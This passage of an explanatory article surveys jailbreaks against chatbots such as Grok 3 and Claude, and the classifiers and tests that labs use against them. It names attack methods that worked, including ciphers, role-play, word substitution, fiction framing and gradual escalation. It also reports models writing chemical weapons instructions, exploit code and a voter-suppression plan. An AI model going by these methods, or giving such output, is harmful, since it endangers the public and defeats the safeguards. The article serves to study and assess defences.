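One part of the episode was closer to a jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that Walls briefly got Grok 3 past the instruction, and that the model then wrote a foul-mouthed message to Musk and Trump about their posts. In his quoted replies, Babuschkin addressed who had added the instruction, not how easily Grok dropped it. Walls objected partly on legal grounds. He thought an instruction to hide criticism of Musk might raise a First Amendment problem because Musk was working for the US government at the time.

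In the same week, xAI did respond to someone else's complaint about dangerous answers. Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, said that Grok 3 had produced hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. He later said that xAI had added safeguards, but that users could still get around some of them.

Press reports also support Walls's remark that OpenAI, unlike Google, threatened to suspend users who sought a model's hidden reasoning. (Walls said that OpenAI filters such requests too.) Futurism reported in 2024 that the company was warning users who asked about the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" triggered the warning, while others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. OpenAI explained that it wanted to read the model's unfiltered reasoning itself, and that it would have to filter this text before showing it to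 users.

Google was more open at first. Understanding AI noted that the company showed the reasoning of its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. By the time Walls compared the two companies, Google had switched to summaries, and users were protesting in a thread called *Massive Regression* on its developer forum. Both companies were then hiding the full reasoning, so Walls was comparing how they treated people who tried to see it. OpenAI's warnings began before Walls's 2025 posts and went to users in general, so they weren't a reaction to Walls. They also protect the hidden reasoning, not the model's refusals.

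The labs have not publicly answered Walls's jailbreaks, but they may have acted on them. A company can add a conversation to its training data or its tests without outsiders being able to tell.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one that checks the user's message and one that checks the model's answer. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed content, such as a recipe for mustard, and forbidden content, such as a recipe for mustard gas. It then used Claude to generate many example prompts and answers of each kind, translated some of them, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the chatbot.

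Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. They included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% doesn't describe ordinary attempts. Adding the classifiers increased computing power use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

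People did better than the machine-written prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of Claude protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole subject. The conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

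Replacing words could work because the second classifier read the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This took about 50% more computing power than the old pair, so they added a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful stage.

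In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic found that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds only about 1% to the computation required. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. But outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools and a lot of effort did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

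Reading the whole exchange should help against gradual escalation, in which the last message can look innocent on its own. But Anthropic's probe could be a weak point, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an escalating conversation made a forbidden answer look harmless to their own probe. The problem may not affect Anthropic's probe, which reads a different model and was trained differently, and Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its answers. Anthropic's announcement gives no separate figure for gradual escalation.

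The bigger limitation is that the classifiers cover few subjects. Anthropic built these ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has others for cyberattacks. None of them is designed to interrupt a conversation in which Claude gradually comes to describe itself as a "Buddhist ideal". A classifier needs a definition of forbidden content, and it is hard to write one that allows a chatbot's fifth remark about its own nature but blocks its fortieth. Developers therefore rely mostly on the model's training, and partly on the system prompt, to limit this sort of drift.

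### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually cautious cybersecurity classifiers. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and access began returning on 1 July.

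Accounts differ on which jailbreak led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Andre Hall of 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, instead blamed a viral jailbreak by someone known as Pliny the Liberator. Hall wrote this in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), two weeks before Anthropic gave its full account. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, since the company had by then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. On the day of the order, Anthropic had complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

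Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company stood to benefit from this conclusion because its newest product was off the market, but other researchers who had the report could check the comparison.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover every variation of the technique, and the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic relaxed its restrictions somewhat with Claude Opus 5, released in July, by letting users search source code for vulnerabilities.

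After the dispute Anthropic published the details of its draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it helps with
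- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The first of these depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today any scanner can find it, so the same jailbreak would score zero on this point, which ends the scoring.

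Gradual escalation would get a mixed score. The public availability of the method would raise its severity rating, but the skill and many retries it takes would lower it. The scale wouldn't cover Walls's conversation with Opus 4 because it had nothing to do with hacking.

### Known jailbreaks on newer Claude models

Hall also published a count of how many known jailbreaks still work on each new Claude model. 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tests them on new models as they come out. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

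This is good evidence that old jailbreaks are becoming less useful, but the last figure is probably too low, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 within days and Hall expected the count to rise once testing resumed. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. The Opus 4.7 count would mean a success rate of 87% if the catalogue held 150 jailbreaks, but less than 3% if it held 5,000. 0DIN sells a scanner for such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to stress that every model has some, though not an obvious reason to exaggerate the improvement.

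The count also doesn't show what improved. Fable 5 has unusually strict classifiers, so a jailbreak might fail on it even if the underlying model is as easy to persuade as before. And a catalogue is best suited to jailbreaks that someone can write down and reuse, so a model could resist every one in it and still give in to someone who escalates gradually and patiently.

### Long conversations with Claude Opus 5

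Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the model with and without its classifiers. By the July release, Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak that worked with the classifiers on. In its own cybersecurity tests, an attacker model could send up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever it got stuck, much as a person using Crescendo edits a refused message. Anthropic reported a very low success rate.

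Three outside companies also tried to break the safeguards. Trajectory Labs completed one of the set tasks after about 100 hours, using a method it didn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none with 150 attempts at each task.

The tests without classifiers are closer to Walls's demonstrations. Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of users with particular goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users over several turns. In the election tests, for example, the user escalated step by step towards things like targeted voter manipulation. A conversation passed only if Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout.

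| Subject | Single harmful or risky messages handled safely | Conversations passed | Conversations passed with the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99% | 69% | 90% |

The model clearly did worse in conversations, but here too the extra turns alone could explain much of the gap. If each reply had an independent 98.5% chance of being appropriate, only

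$$0.985^{10} \approx 86\%$$

of ten-turn conversations would pass. The two kinds of test also used different prompts and grading. Many of the problems Anthropic described in the self-harm conversations, such as overlong replies, weren't jailbreaks.

The system prompt made a large difference on two of the three subjects, but businesses that build on Claude through its developer interface don't get that prompt and would have to write something similar themselves.

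Anthropic's reviewers also found that failures across several subjects clustered in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mockup. In an example from outside the company, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that, after a very long exchange that began as fiction, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plan for discouraging Americans from voting. Opus 4.6 was an older model, but paying users could still choose it.

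Opus 5 doesn't seem much better at this than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 passed 91% of the election conversations and Opus 4.8 passed 90%, a difference well within the margin of error. 0DIN's count fell sharply between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but scores on Anthropic's own conversation tests barely changed across the same generation of models. Fable 5 passed 88% of the election conversations when Anthropic removed its classifiers. This suggests that much of the recent progress against jailbreaks has come from the classifiers.

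### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published recent jailbreak results comparable to these. OpenAI did test o3, one of the models on which Walls said gradual escalation still helped. It used a standard set of forbidden requests and a harder set, checked with an automated grader whether the answers broke its policies, and found o3 about as safe as o1. But o3 dates from 2025, and a model that does well on a fixed set of requests can still answer forbidden ones in a long conversation.

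The Opus 5 system card compares companies on prompt injection. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 2% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and it cautions that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was a target. The ranking may not hold for jailbreaks, because they come from the user the model is supposed to help, and it can't ignore the user the way it can learn to ignore instructions inside a document.
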